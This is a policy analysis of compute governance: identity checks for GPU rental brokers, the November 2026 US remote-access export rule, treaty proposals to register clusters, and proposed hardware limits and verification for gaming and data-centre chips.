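A rental broker could check a customer's identity document for a dollar or two, and large Chinese cloud companies already check even their smallest customers. US law doesn't generally require such checks. One American proposal would have covered small renters but appears to have stalled, and the rule that took effect in November 2026 applies only to very large amounts of computing. An identity check also tells a broker little about what someone will do with a few hours on one GPU.

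### From hackers to AI developers

The US government first proposed identity checks for cloud customers as a defence against foreign hackers who rented American servers. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order covered services that let customers run software they choose. On a plain reading, that includes a GPU broker with no machines of its own, because the definition depends on what the customer gets.

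Janet Egan and Lennart Heim adapted the idea to AI in an October 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Two months later, they recommended the scheme to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023). Providers would verify the identity of any customer whose computing passed a threshold, watch for fraud and evasion, and refuse customers who posed a security risk.

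Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, so that the checks would burden few companies. At Runpod's cluster price, that much computing would cost about $450 million. Vast.ai's revenue from all its customers is about $1 million a month, so the checks would not have applied to the marketplaces. Below the threshold, Heim and Egan mainly wanted providers to give the government statistics every six months on how much computing customers in each region had contracted.

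In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required every US cloud provider to run a "customer identification programme" for foreign customers. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and kept the records for two years after an account closed. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed similar programmes. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

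Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the identity requirement had no minimum rental size, so it would have covered someone in France who rented one gaming card for an evening. Providers would also have had to question American customers, at least to establish that they were American.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the AI reports, in January 2025. The revocation left the 2021 order in place, but Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule since. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, wrote in May that Chinese companies could still legally rent advanced chips, even in data centres inside the United States.

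### Which duties could a broker carry out?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers could help enforce AI rules in four roles. It compares this to aviation, where airlines must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. But the paper focuses on companies that own and operate data centres, and on customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A broker that owns no machines can fill some of the four roles better than others.

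| Role | What it involves | Could a broker do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protecting models, data and machines from theft and attack | Only partly; it can set standards for hosts but doesn't control their buildings or computers |
| Record keeper | Recording who uses how much computing | Yes; it already needs most of this for billing |
| Verifier | Checking identities, and some facts about the work | Identities, yes; the work, only with data from the host's machine |
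| Enforcer | Refusing or ending service | Yes, on its own platform |

Brokers are best suited to keeping records. If police connect a harmful model to a rented machine, the host probably can't name the customer, but the broker can at least provide the account, payment and rental history.

Verifying what customers do is harder at small scale. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell large-scale training from other work, without reading the customer's code. A large training run keeps thousands of linked GPUs busy for weeks, whereas a small fine-tuning job looks like many other uses of one GPU. Heim and colleagues also say that providers cannot currently verify details such as the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data.

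### What does the November 2026 rule require?

BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that position by controlling the chips used to provide the service. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.

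"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster explains. At about 15,824 TPP each, that is equal to about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

Renting 758 H100s would cost about $2.6 million a month at Runpod's cluster price. At 30% of peak speed, they would take about five days to perform 10^23 operations and about 17 months to perform 10^25.

The rule targets large data-centre operators. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed International built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. Tan describes a Japanese provider's $1.2 billion deal to give Tencent access to 15,000 B200s, about 45 times the threshold. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which would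 be about seven times the threshold if they were B200s.

The rule covers companies according to where they are based, mostly regardless of what they want the GPUs for. The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. A Chinese start-up that rents eight H100s reaches about 1% of the threshold. The rule doesn't cover an independent developer in Ohio or Germany, no matter how many GPUs they rent or what they do with them.

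An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading these customers over several connected sites, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether an operator has to count all its Chinese customers together, because the rule's introduction, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another.

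Data centres and chip exporters must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later begins to provide significant computing power to these companies, its owner, its operator or whoever transfers the chips needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

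### Does the rule cover marketplaces?

Most marketplace hosts probably fall outside the rule because they are separate businesses whose machines do not work together as a unified whole. A network that moves jobs between gaming PCs does balance workloads, but a home PC is unlikely to count as a data centre.

The rule covers the chip classes that BIS already controls, which include chips designed for games if their TPP is at least 4,800. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so about 1,790 of them could put a data centre over the rule's threshold. The RTX 5080, at about 3,600, would not count.

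The due-diligence duty is poorly suited to brokers. A host with 800 H100s may not know who its customers are, and the broker who does know owns no chips. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so the duty probably still applies to a host that rents through a broker. To comply, the host would need the broker to check who owns each customer and share the result.

BIS could still clarify this, as it is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method for adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise.

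The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States, where Chinese companies can still legally build data centres and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself, both in the United States and overseas. If it did, Tan expects that providers would have to verify that their customers were either unrestricted or licensed. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Gear Live, and the Senate had yet to vote on it by the summer. Nanos and colleagues listed it as still pending in early December. The law would cover only foreign access to controlled chips, so it would not apply to an American who rents one GPU to make abusive images.

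### What do brokers check today?

A person can usually rent one GPU with only an email address and a way to pay. Marketplaces' terms typically ban illegal uses and customers under sanctions, and let the company suspend accounts. But customers only promise to comply with these bans, and the broker may never check whether they do.

Some providers ask certain customers for more information, such as an identity document after a suspicious payment. Hyperscalers often set a low initial limit on GPUs and make new customers apply to raise it. These limits help ration scarce chips and reduce the damage from stolen credit cards, which criminals have used to rent servers for cryptocurrency mining.

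Large orders usually involve sales staff, a contract, and checks on the company and its credit, because a provider that sets aside hundreds of GPUs for a year needs to know that the customer exists and can pay. These checks may identify the company's owners, but they don't have to cover what it will train.

Brokers often check hosts more carefully than customers. Vast.ai and Runpod both check hosts' identities. Paying hosts brings tax and anti-money-laundering duties, and a bad host could steal customers' data. Customers pay in advance, so the broker has little financial reason to identify them. Still, the host checks show that an open marketplace can handle identity documents from more than 1,000 people and firms.

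### Real-name checks in China

Chinese cloud companies check customers on a much larger scale. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that provide network access and certain other online services to obtain users' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who won't provide them. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud require real-name registration for servers in mainland China. Individuals can register with a national identity card, often through a payment or messaging app that has already checked it, and companies use their business licence.

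This applies to someone renting one cheap server as well as to a company renting thousands of GPUs. The law may not cover every small GPU rental site, because it does not mention computing power specifically. Specialist GPU sites in China also have real-name procedures, but some may require them only for certain services.

Identity checks are easier in China than they would be for an American marketplace. Chinese adults have a national identity number, and their phone numbers and payment accounts are linked to it. An American broker serves people from many countries, with different documents and no common database. China's system also helps its government connect people with what they do online, which is a good reason for other countries not to copy it in full.

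### How much would checks cost?

Document checks are cheap. The payment company Stripe has advertised them at $1.50 each. At that price, checking all of Vast.ai's 14,000 monthly paying customers once would cost about $21,000, or 2% of one month's revenue.

The cost of a check matters more for customers who rent only once. The day-long fine-tuning job described earlier costs about $20. A broker that keeps 10% earns $2 from it, and the check would cost three quarters of that. On a two-hour rental of a gaming card, the broker would lose money.

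Losing customers could cost brokers more than the checks themselves. Someone who wants to try an idea for an hour may not bother to find a passport, especially if a competitor doesn't ask for one. This gives each broker a reason not to be the first to require checks. A law requiring all brokers to check their customers would remove part of that problem.

Asking customers what they will use the GPUs for is far more expensive, because a person has to read each answer and decide whether to believe it. If staff paid $40 an hour spent 30 minutes on each of 14,000 customers, it would cost $280,000, more than a quarter of Vast.ai's monthly revenue. Staff would have to ask again whenever a customer started a different kind of work.

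Brokers could therefore check customers more closely as their spending rises. The table shows how that might work and how much computing each amount would buy on H100s rented at Runpod's November price and running at 30% of peak speed.

| Monthly spending | Computing power | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | Up to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 25 of the day-long fine-tuning jobs | A traceable payment method and a search of sanctions lists |
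| $500 to $50,000 | Up to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | An identity document |
| Over $50,000 | More than 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | Company registration, ultimate owners and stated purpose |

With revenue of $1 million a month, Vast.ai could have at most 20 customers in the top tier, few enough for staff to examine each one. At most 2,000 of its 14,000 customers could spend $500 or more a month. If the company counts only its own share of payments as revenue, both limits would be several times higher, but most customers would probably still be in the lowest tier.

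Tan favours a similar approach for controls on foreign customers. Strict checks would apply to companies on the US government's Entity List and their affiliates, and passing a compute threshold would trigger an audit. Tan warns that BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware, so providers would have to do most of the work.

### Orders split between providers

Tiers are less effective if each broker sees only its own part of a customer's spending. Someone who spends $20,000 with each of three brokers would pass the top threshold without any of them noticing. Banks have the same problem with customers who split up cash deposits, and US law makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid a bank's reporting requirement. A law on computing power could likewise make it a crime to split spending between brokers to avoid checks.

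Heim and Egan suggest letting providers compare their records of customers near the threshold without showing each other their customer lists. The technique is called private set intersection. One common version works like this:

1. Two brokers use the same formula to turn each customer's verified identity, such as a company registration number, into a large number, x.
2. The first broker raises each of its numbers to a secret power, a, and sends the results. The second does the same with its own secret power, b. They use a form of arithmetic in which it is impractical to work backwards to x.
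3. Each broker raises the numbers it received to its own secret power.
4. A customer of both brokers now produces the same result on both lists, because (x^a)^b = (x^b)^a. The other entries look like random numbers.

The brokers learn which customers they share and can then add up each one's use. This works only if both brokers have the same reliable identifier for each customer, so they would have to check identities first. An email address isn't enough, since one person can have several. The method would also miss customers' use of brokers that didn't take part.

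Rival companies could also misuse information about each other's largest customers, which raises a competition concern. Heim and Egan propose that information for their regional statistics flow only from companies to the government.

### Foreign and token-based platforms

A US rule would also push some customers to foreign platforms. Heim and Egan warned that if the United States acted alone, customers might move to less regulated countries and cloud companies might follow them. They advised cooperation with other governments. Tan adds that strict checks could encourage data centres in Southeast Asia to replace American chips with Chinese ones.

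The 2024 draft rule was meant to address this by covering foreign resellers of American cloud services, but it would have had less influence over a foreign marketplace whose hosts were also foreign. A government can require foreign platforms to follow its rules if they serve customers in its territory, but a small platform with no local office or bank account has little to lose by refusing.

Regulators may not know whom to regulate in token-based networks, where software may match the host and the customer without any company handling the transaction. Financial regulators have faced the same problem with cryptocurrency trading. In 2021 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, advised governments to look for people who keep control or sufficient influence over a service, even if its operators call it decentralised. Many GPU networks have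 a company that develops the software or runs the main website, and that company could check users. If there were no such company, regulators could only require the hosts to check customers, and hosts may be numerous and hard to find.

Payment companies have influence where regulators don't. Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people followed pressure from payment companies. A government could require card processors to serve only brokers that check their customers, which would affect foreign platforms that want card payments. But payment companies may drop a whole category of business to avoid trouble, and a legitimate company that loses its account may have nowhere to appeal.

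Governments could also impose duties on chip owners. Some of the export licences described earlier already require buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Nvidia also plans to verify the location of chips at neoclouds outside the United States, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This would not identify the renters. These duties suit large data centres but would do little about a host renting out two gaming cards.

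### Privacy and false alarms

Identity records can leak. In 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole personal data on about 35 million users of the internet company SK Communications. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign websites.

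A broker could use a specialist company to check a customer's passport. The specialist would tell the broker only that the customer had passed, and would disclose the name if a court ordered it to. This would keep passport scans away from small start-ups with weak security, but it would make the specialist a more attractive target for hackers.

Monitoring the work itself would be much more intrusive. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they technically could. A small broker might also lack staff who could interpret customers' files.

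Automatic warnings would mostly flag innocent customers, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose 10 of a broker's 14,000 customers intend serious harm, and a warning system catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. About 280 innocent customers would be flagged, so 97% of the warnings would be false. The broker would lose many legitimate customers if it closed every flagged account, and staff who investigated each account might still find nothing to distinguish the nine harmful customers from the rest.

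Checks on nationality could also lead to unfair refusals. The November rule concerns where companies are based, but a cautious broker might turn away a Chinese student at an American university to avoid the risk. A clear threshold makes this less likely, because a student with one GPU is far below 12,000,000 TPP.

### What can an identity check achieve?

Identity checks could deter some people and help investigators trace others. Someone who wants to make sexual images of a classmate may hesitate if a company has a copy of their driving licence. If they go ahead and the police trace the images to a rented GPU, the broker's records could give the police a name instead of an unused email address. Brokers would need to keep those records long enough to be useful, since victims may discover the images months later.

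A card payment already helps identify a customer, because the bank that issued the card has usually identified its owner. A document check therefore adds less for these customers than for those whose payments can't be traced to a name.

Neither check shows what the customer plans to do. Training an adapter of a real person for 15 minutes, as in the guides described earlier, would cost about 22 cents on an RTX 4090 at Runpod's price. The broker would see a verified customer running popular image software for 15 minutes, and would see the same thing if an artist trained an adapter on their own paintings. If a form asked about purpose, a customer with bad intentions could lie.

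Other companies can better judge what a model is for because they see the result. A model-sharing site can read an adapter's name, description and sample images, and a social network can respond when a victim reports a picture. If they find a crime, a broker's records could help identify the person who trained the model, provided that person rented a GPU rather than using a card at home.

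## Should rules for AI chips cover consumer cards?

US export rules already cover the fastest gaming cards, but exporters can often ship them under an exception that doesn't cover the best data-centre GPUs. Two recent proposals for much stricter control of AI chips would also spare ordinary gamers. The harder cases are people and small firms with dozens of cards, and the possibility that ordinary computers become powerful enough to matter for AI development.

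### Where does US law draw the line?

Since October 2023, BIS's controls on AI chips have depended partly on what a chip is for. A chip "designed or marketed" for data centres can need a licence at a TPP as low as 1,600, if its TPP per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Any other chip comes under these controls only if its TPP is at least 4,800.

The RTX 5080, for example, has a TPP of about 3,600 and a chip area of 378 square millimetres, or about 9.5 TPP per square millimetre. The strictest category for data-centre chips starts at 5.92. Nvidia would therefore need a licence to send the same chip to China as a data-centre product, but these controls don't apply to the gaming card.

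The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are above the limit, with TPPs of about 5,300 and 6,700. They can still qualify for a licence exception because Nvidia designed them for games. To use the exception for China, an exporter has to notify BIS at least 25 days before exporting, and BIS can refuse. IAPS concluded in 2024 that Chinese buyers could probably get some high-end gaming cards legally, and got others through illegal trade.

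The exception oddly leaves out the A100, from 2020, even though its TPP of about 5,000 is lower than the RTX 5090's. Excluding it makes more sense when chips are used in groups, because A100s have fast direct links to each other and RTX 5090s don't. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 is harder to classify because it has the same chip design as the RTX 5090 but three times the memory, and Nvidia sells one version for workstations and another for servers.

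### Why did IAPS advise keeping the line?

A rule based only on measurements would be clearer than one based on how chips are marketed, but Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below such limits. The first US controls, in October 2022, applied to fast chips whose links carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then sold China the A800, a version of the A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. A year after the first controls, BIS removed link speed from the test, and the new rules covered the RTX 4090. Nvidia then released the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower card with a TPP of about 4,700.

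IAPS therefore advised BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and other chips for now, while looking for a technical definition to replace it. IAPS knew of no proposed definition that could withstand this kind of redesign.

In the meantime, IAPS wanted BIS to narrow the exception. The exception would not cover exports to companies on US restriction lists or their close associates, or any future gaming card that was highly suitable for large AI jobs. To use it, exporters would have to investigate their buyers. IAPS thought this practical because a handful of US companies dominate the market. It also asked those companies to make gaming cards more clearly different from data-centre GPUs, and to refuse support to customers in countries of concern who seemed to be using gaming cards in data centres.

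The simulations behind these recommendations suggested that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards, and that better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. The stockpile could replicate GPT-4 quickly, but would probably provide no more than a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. IAPS expected demand for gaming cards to depend mainly on how good those Chinese chips became.

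Since January 2026, BIS has also considered licences to sell China the H200, which has more than twice the TPP of an RTX 5090. A Chinese company that can get H200s has little reason to build a data centre from gaming cards. The case for tightening the exception is therefore weaker than in 2024, although a company that BIS would never license might still want gaming cards.

All of this concerns exports. None of it affects someone who buys 50 gaming cards in Texas and uses them there.

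### Registering clusters

A limit on cluster size would apply to that buyer, whatever the chips were designed for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and inspectors would monitor it. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the treaty would also ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, and would allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring.

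The limit in gaming cards depends on how the treaty measures speed. In TPP, it would be about 253,000 cards, but TPP counts gaming cards' fast low-precision arithmetic, which training seldom uses. On the 16-bit measure used earlier, which leaves that arithmetic out, the limit would be about twice as many cards.

| Card | Cards equal to 16 H100s, by TPP | By 16-bit training speed | Maximum power |
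|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 75 | 22–43 kW |
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 96 | 22–43 kW |
| RTX 5080 | 70 | 140 | 25–50 kW |
| RTX 3090 | 111 | 223 | 39–78 kW |

At $5,000 each, the RTX 5090s would cost $190,000 to $375,000. Hardly anyone has that many at home, so the likely owners are former mining firms, small cloud companies, animation studios, university departments and the larger hosts on rental marketplaces. The average Vast.ai host, with about 20 GPUs, would be below the limit even if all of them were RTX 5090s.

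The treaty could cover some owners who would not expect it. A gaming café with 80 RTX 5080 computers would be over the limit when measured by TPP but well under it when measured by training speed. Whether the café counts would depend on how the treaty defines an AI chip and a cluster. The secondhand V100 cluster that Cao and colleagues built is almost exactly at the limit on both measures, although its GPUs would have cost less than $8,000 in March 2026.

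The threshold of 16 is low enough that breaking the treaty with a single unregistered cluster would be slow. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need more than six years to reach the banned level of pretraining and about eight months to reach the banned level of fine-tuning. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in under a month, so some of the training that the treaty is meant to monitor could happen on hardware that nobody has to register.

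Rahman calculated that hardware below the proposed registration limit could still reach legal training thresholds, though at a higher cost. Rahman recommends that regulators consider memory as well as speed when deciding which clusters owners must register. Setting a much lower limit instead would soon affect hobbyists. If the limit were one H100-equivalent, measured by TPP, someone with three RTX 5090s would have to register.

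### What would Plan A do?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a larger agreement called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence until 2040. The project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under the plan Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten, factories that make AI chips would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would do the same, and would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres would also register and meet strict security standards. Eventually, their chips would have software that let either government stop them from working.

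Alexander says that people would not need a licence for a phone or laptop. As a rough guide, he notes that an H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper device almost certainly doesn't contain a chip of that kind. That guide fails in the secondhand market, where used 40-gigabyte A100s were listed on eBay in 2026 for $1,900 to $4,000, less than the price of a new RTX 5090. If Plan A counts the A100 as an AI chip and sets no minimum number of chips, a student with one old A100 would have to register even though a neighbour with a faster gaming card would not.

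Plan A leaves consumer devices alone because they are so inefficient for training in large groups. Rough arithmetic supports the earlier estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. If there are 7 billion of these devices and the model needs 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, each device in a group of 5% would have to contribute about 33 billion operations per second. A recent phone's graphics chip can peak at more than a trillion operations per second, so the estimate allows for devices that are often switched off and spend most of their time waiting for data.

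But gaming cards are far faster than phones, so an average over all devices is a poor guide to them. On the earlier estimates, about 430,000 cards with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, just over 1% of such cards, have the same combined peak speed as the 43,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 operations in three months. The cards would lose much more of their speed to slow connections than the H100s would, so more than 430,000 would be needed. Even 430,000 cards would draw more than 100 megawatts, which supports Alexander's view that nobody could organise such a project in secret.

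Under the plan, governments might cap production of consumer hardware if it seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, and let manufacturers trade permits. They could also require new designs that can't train AI, or cap only the old designs. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom. The permits would raise prices as a tax would, but buyers would not need a licence.

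A trigger based on the amount of hardware doesn't account for better algorithms. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling about sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a job that takes 5% to 10% of the world's devices today would take less than 0.3% in two years, even if production didn't grow. Plan A aims to prevent this by slowing research on algorithms. It would also require companies to publish the algorithms they develop, which the AI Futures Project expects would discourage them from investing in such research because competitors could use the results.

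Readers of the plan disagreed about whether this would be enough. In the discussion of its launch, one commenter warned that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run dangerous AI on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly supportive review, also expresses doubt about stopping secret projects, because the plan's argument relies on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much computing power those projects would need. If those guesses are too high, the exemption for consumer devices is the part of Plan A most likely to fail.

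### Would chip controls threaten civil liberties?

Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules to US rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can search. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and few people would say it has created a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them.

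Alexander guesses that the rules would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile, and add perhaps a few percent to prices. In a footnote, he says his own estimate was a rise from the 40th to the 75th percentile, while a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th.

Critics reply that AI chips are general-purpose machines. A government can control uranium without monitoring the people who use electricity from a nuclear power station, because uranium has few uses. An AI chip can run a hospital's software, a film studio's effects or a dangerous training run, and the critics know of no technical method that would identify only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy. They also argue that whoever ran a strict system of control could abuse their great power over an important resource. Some of these critics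 object to severe controls on use but still support export controls and customer screening.

The comparison with medicines is weak on this point, because a doctor decides whether a patient needs Xanax before a pharmacy sells it. The equivalent for chips would be an official who approves each computing job, which would be much more intrusive than registering factories.

The best answer to the privacy objection is that inspectors may be able to check a data centre's work without reading most of it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that would work roughly like this:

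1. Devices on the data centre's network cables record the traffic.
2. The operator commits to the records in advance, using short codes calculated from the data, so that nobody can change them later without being noticed.
3. Inspectors choose a few records at random.
4. A computer with no outside connection repeats those calculations and checks that the results match what the operator declared.

Inspectors can detect forbidden work by checking a small sample of the records. If a fraction f of the records comes from forbidden work and inspectors check n records, the chance of finding at least one record of forbidden work is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the records come from forbidden work, checking 300 gives a 95% chance. This assumes that the recording devices miss nothing and that inspectors always recognise forbidden work.

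The design could tell training from everyday use, and could also check that a data centre runs only approved models for permitted purposes. The second ability supports the critics' point about power, because someone would have to decide which models and purposes to permit, even if the method kept customers' data private.

Simpler methods reveal less. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data on power use, network traffic and chip activity. It worked in data centres whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. It also can't show whether the model being trained is dangerous.

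Alexander also replies that leaving AI unregulated has its own risks to freedom, because a single company or government could come to control the most powerful systems. He adds that the export rules of January 2026 already require bank-style checks on chip buyers and their customers, and that few people called those rules dystopian. This is a fair point about consistency, but the rules apply to exporters and cloud companies, while the critics mainly worry about control over what people do with chips.

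For gaming cards, the dispute depends largely on whether the exemption lasts. Recording devices and inspectors are practical in a few thousand data centres, where staff expect security checks. In homes, they would be the surveillance that the critics fear. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some AI agreements but expects detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, to face severe political challenges. Governments would probably meet strong resistance to inspecting home computers too.

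### Could the limits be built into the cards?

Hardware limits would avoid home inspections because the chip itself would restrict its use or report its location. Of these limits, the location checks in the US chip-tracking bills are the closest to being put into use. Supporters want these checks mainly to catch smugglers. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

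Location checks are a poor fit for gaming cards. Data centre chips seldom move and are nearly always online, so a chip that stops responding is a reason to investigate. Gamers switch their computers off, sell them, and take them to friends' houses. Gaming cards are also usually kept in their owners' homes, so a register of their locations would record where private individuals live.

Another idea is a chip that works only while it has a valid licence. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip. Each one checks a digitally signed licence and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

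No working prototype of such controls exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, enough chips would have the controls between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also argues that because no chip can resist every attack, the realistic aim is hardware that shows signs of tampering. Someone has to check for those signs, which again is easier in a data centre than in millions of homes.

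Licences would also let the issuer disable people's graphics cards. A company that went bankrupt or a government that wanted to punish an opponent could leave an owner with a card that no longer worked. A data centre can cover this business risk with a contract, but a teenager with a gaming computer has no such contract.

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what people do with gaming cards. In 2021 it began selling cards that slowed down when they detected Ethereum mining, but the restriction had largely stopped working by mid-2022. Ethereum mining repeated one distinctive calculation. AI training would be harder to detect because it is mostly matrix multiplication, which games now also use to sharpen images and add frames. A limit strict enough to stop training could therefore make games look or run worse.

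Leaving features out of a card works better than trying to detect forbidden uses. Gaming cards without fast direct links are inefficient in large groups whatever software they run, and Nvidia already has commercial reasons to leave those links out. IAPS and Plan A suggest a similar redesign. It would mainly hurt researchers and hobbyists who use gaming cards for small AI projects because they can't afford anything better.

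None of these measures would do much about cards that people already own. A software update can't add security circuits or a protected key to a finished chip, and owners can decline an update that only removes features. Many of the roughly 33 million cards with at least 16 gigabytes of memory would still work years after the first restricted models went on sale, and buyers who wanted to train AI would probably pay extra for them. Registration could cover these older cards from the start, because the duty falls on the owner, but regulators would depend on owners to come forward.
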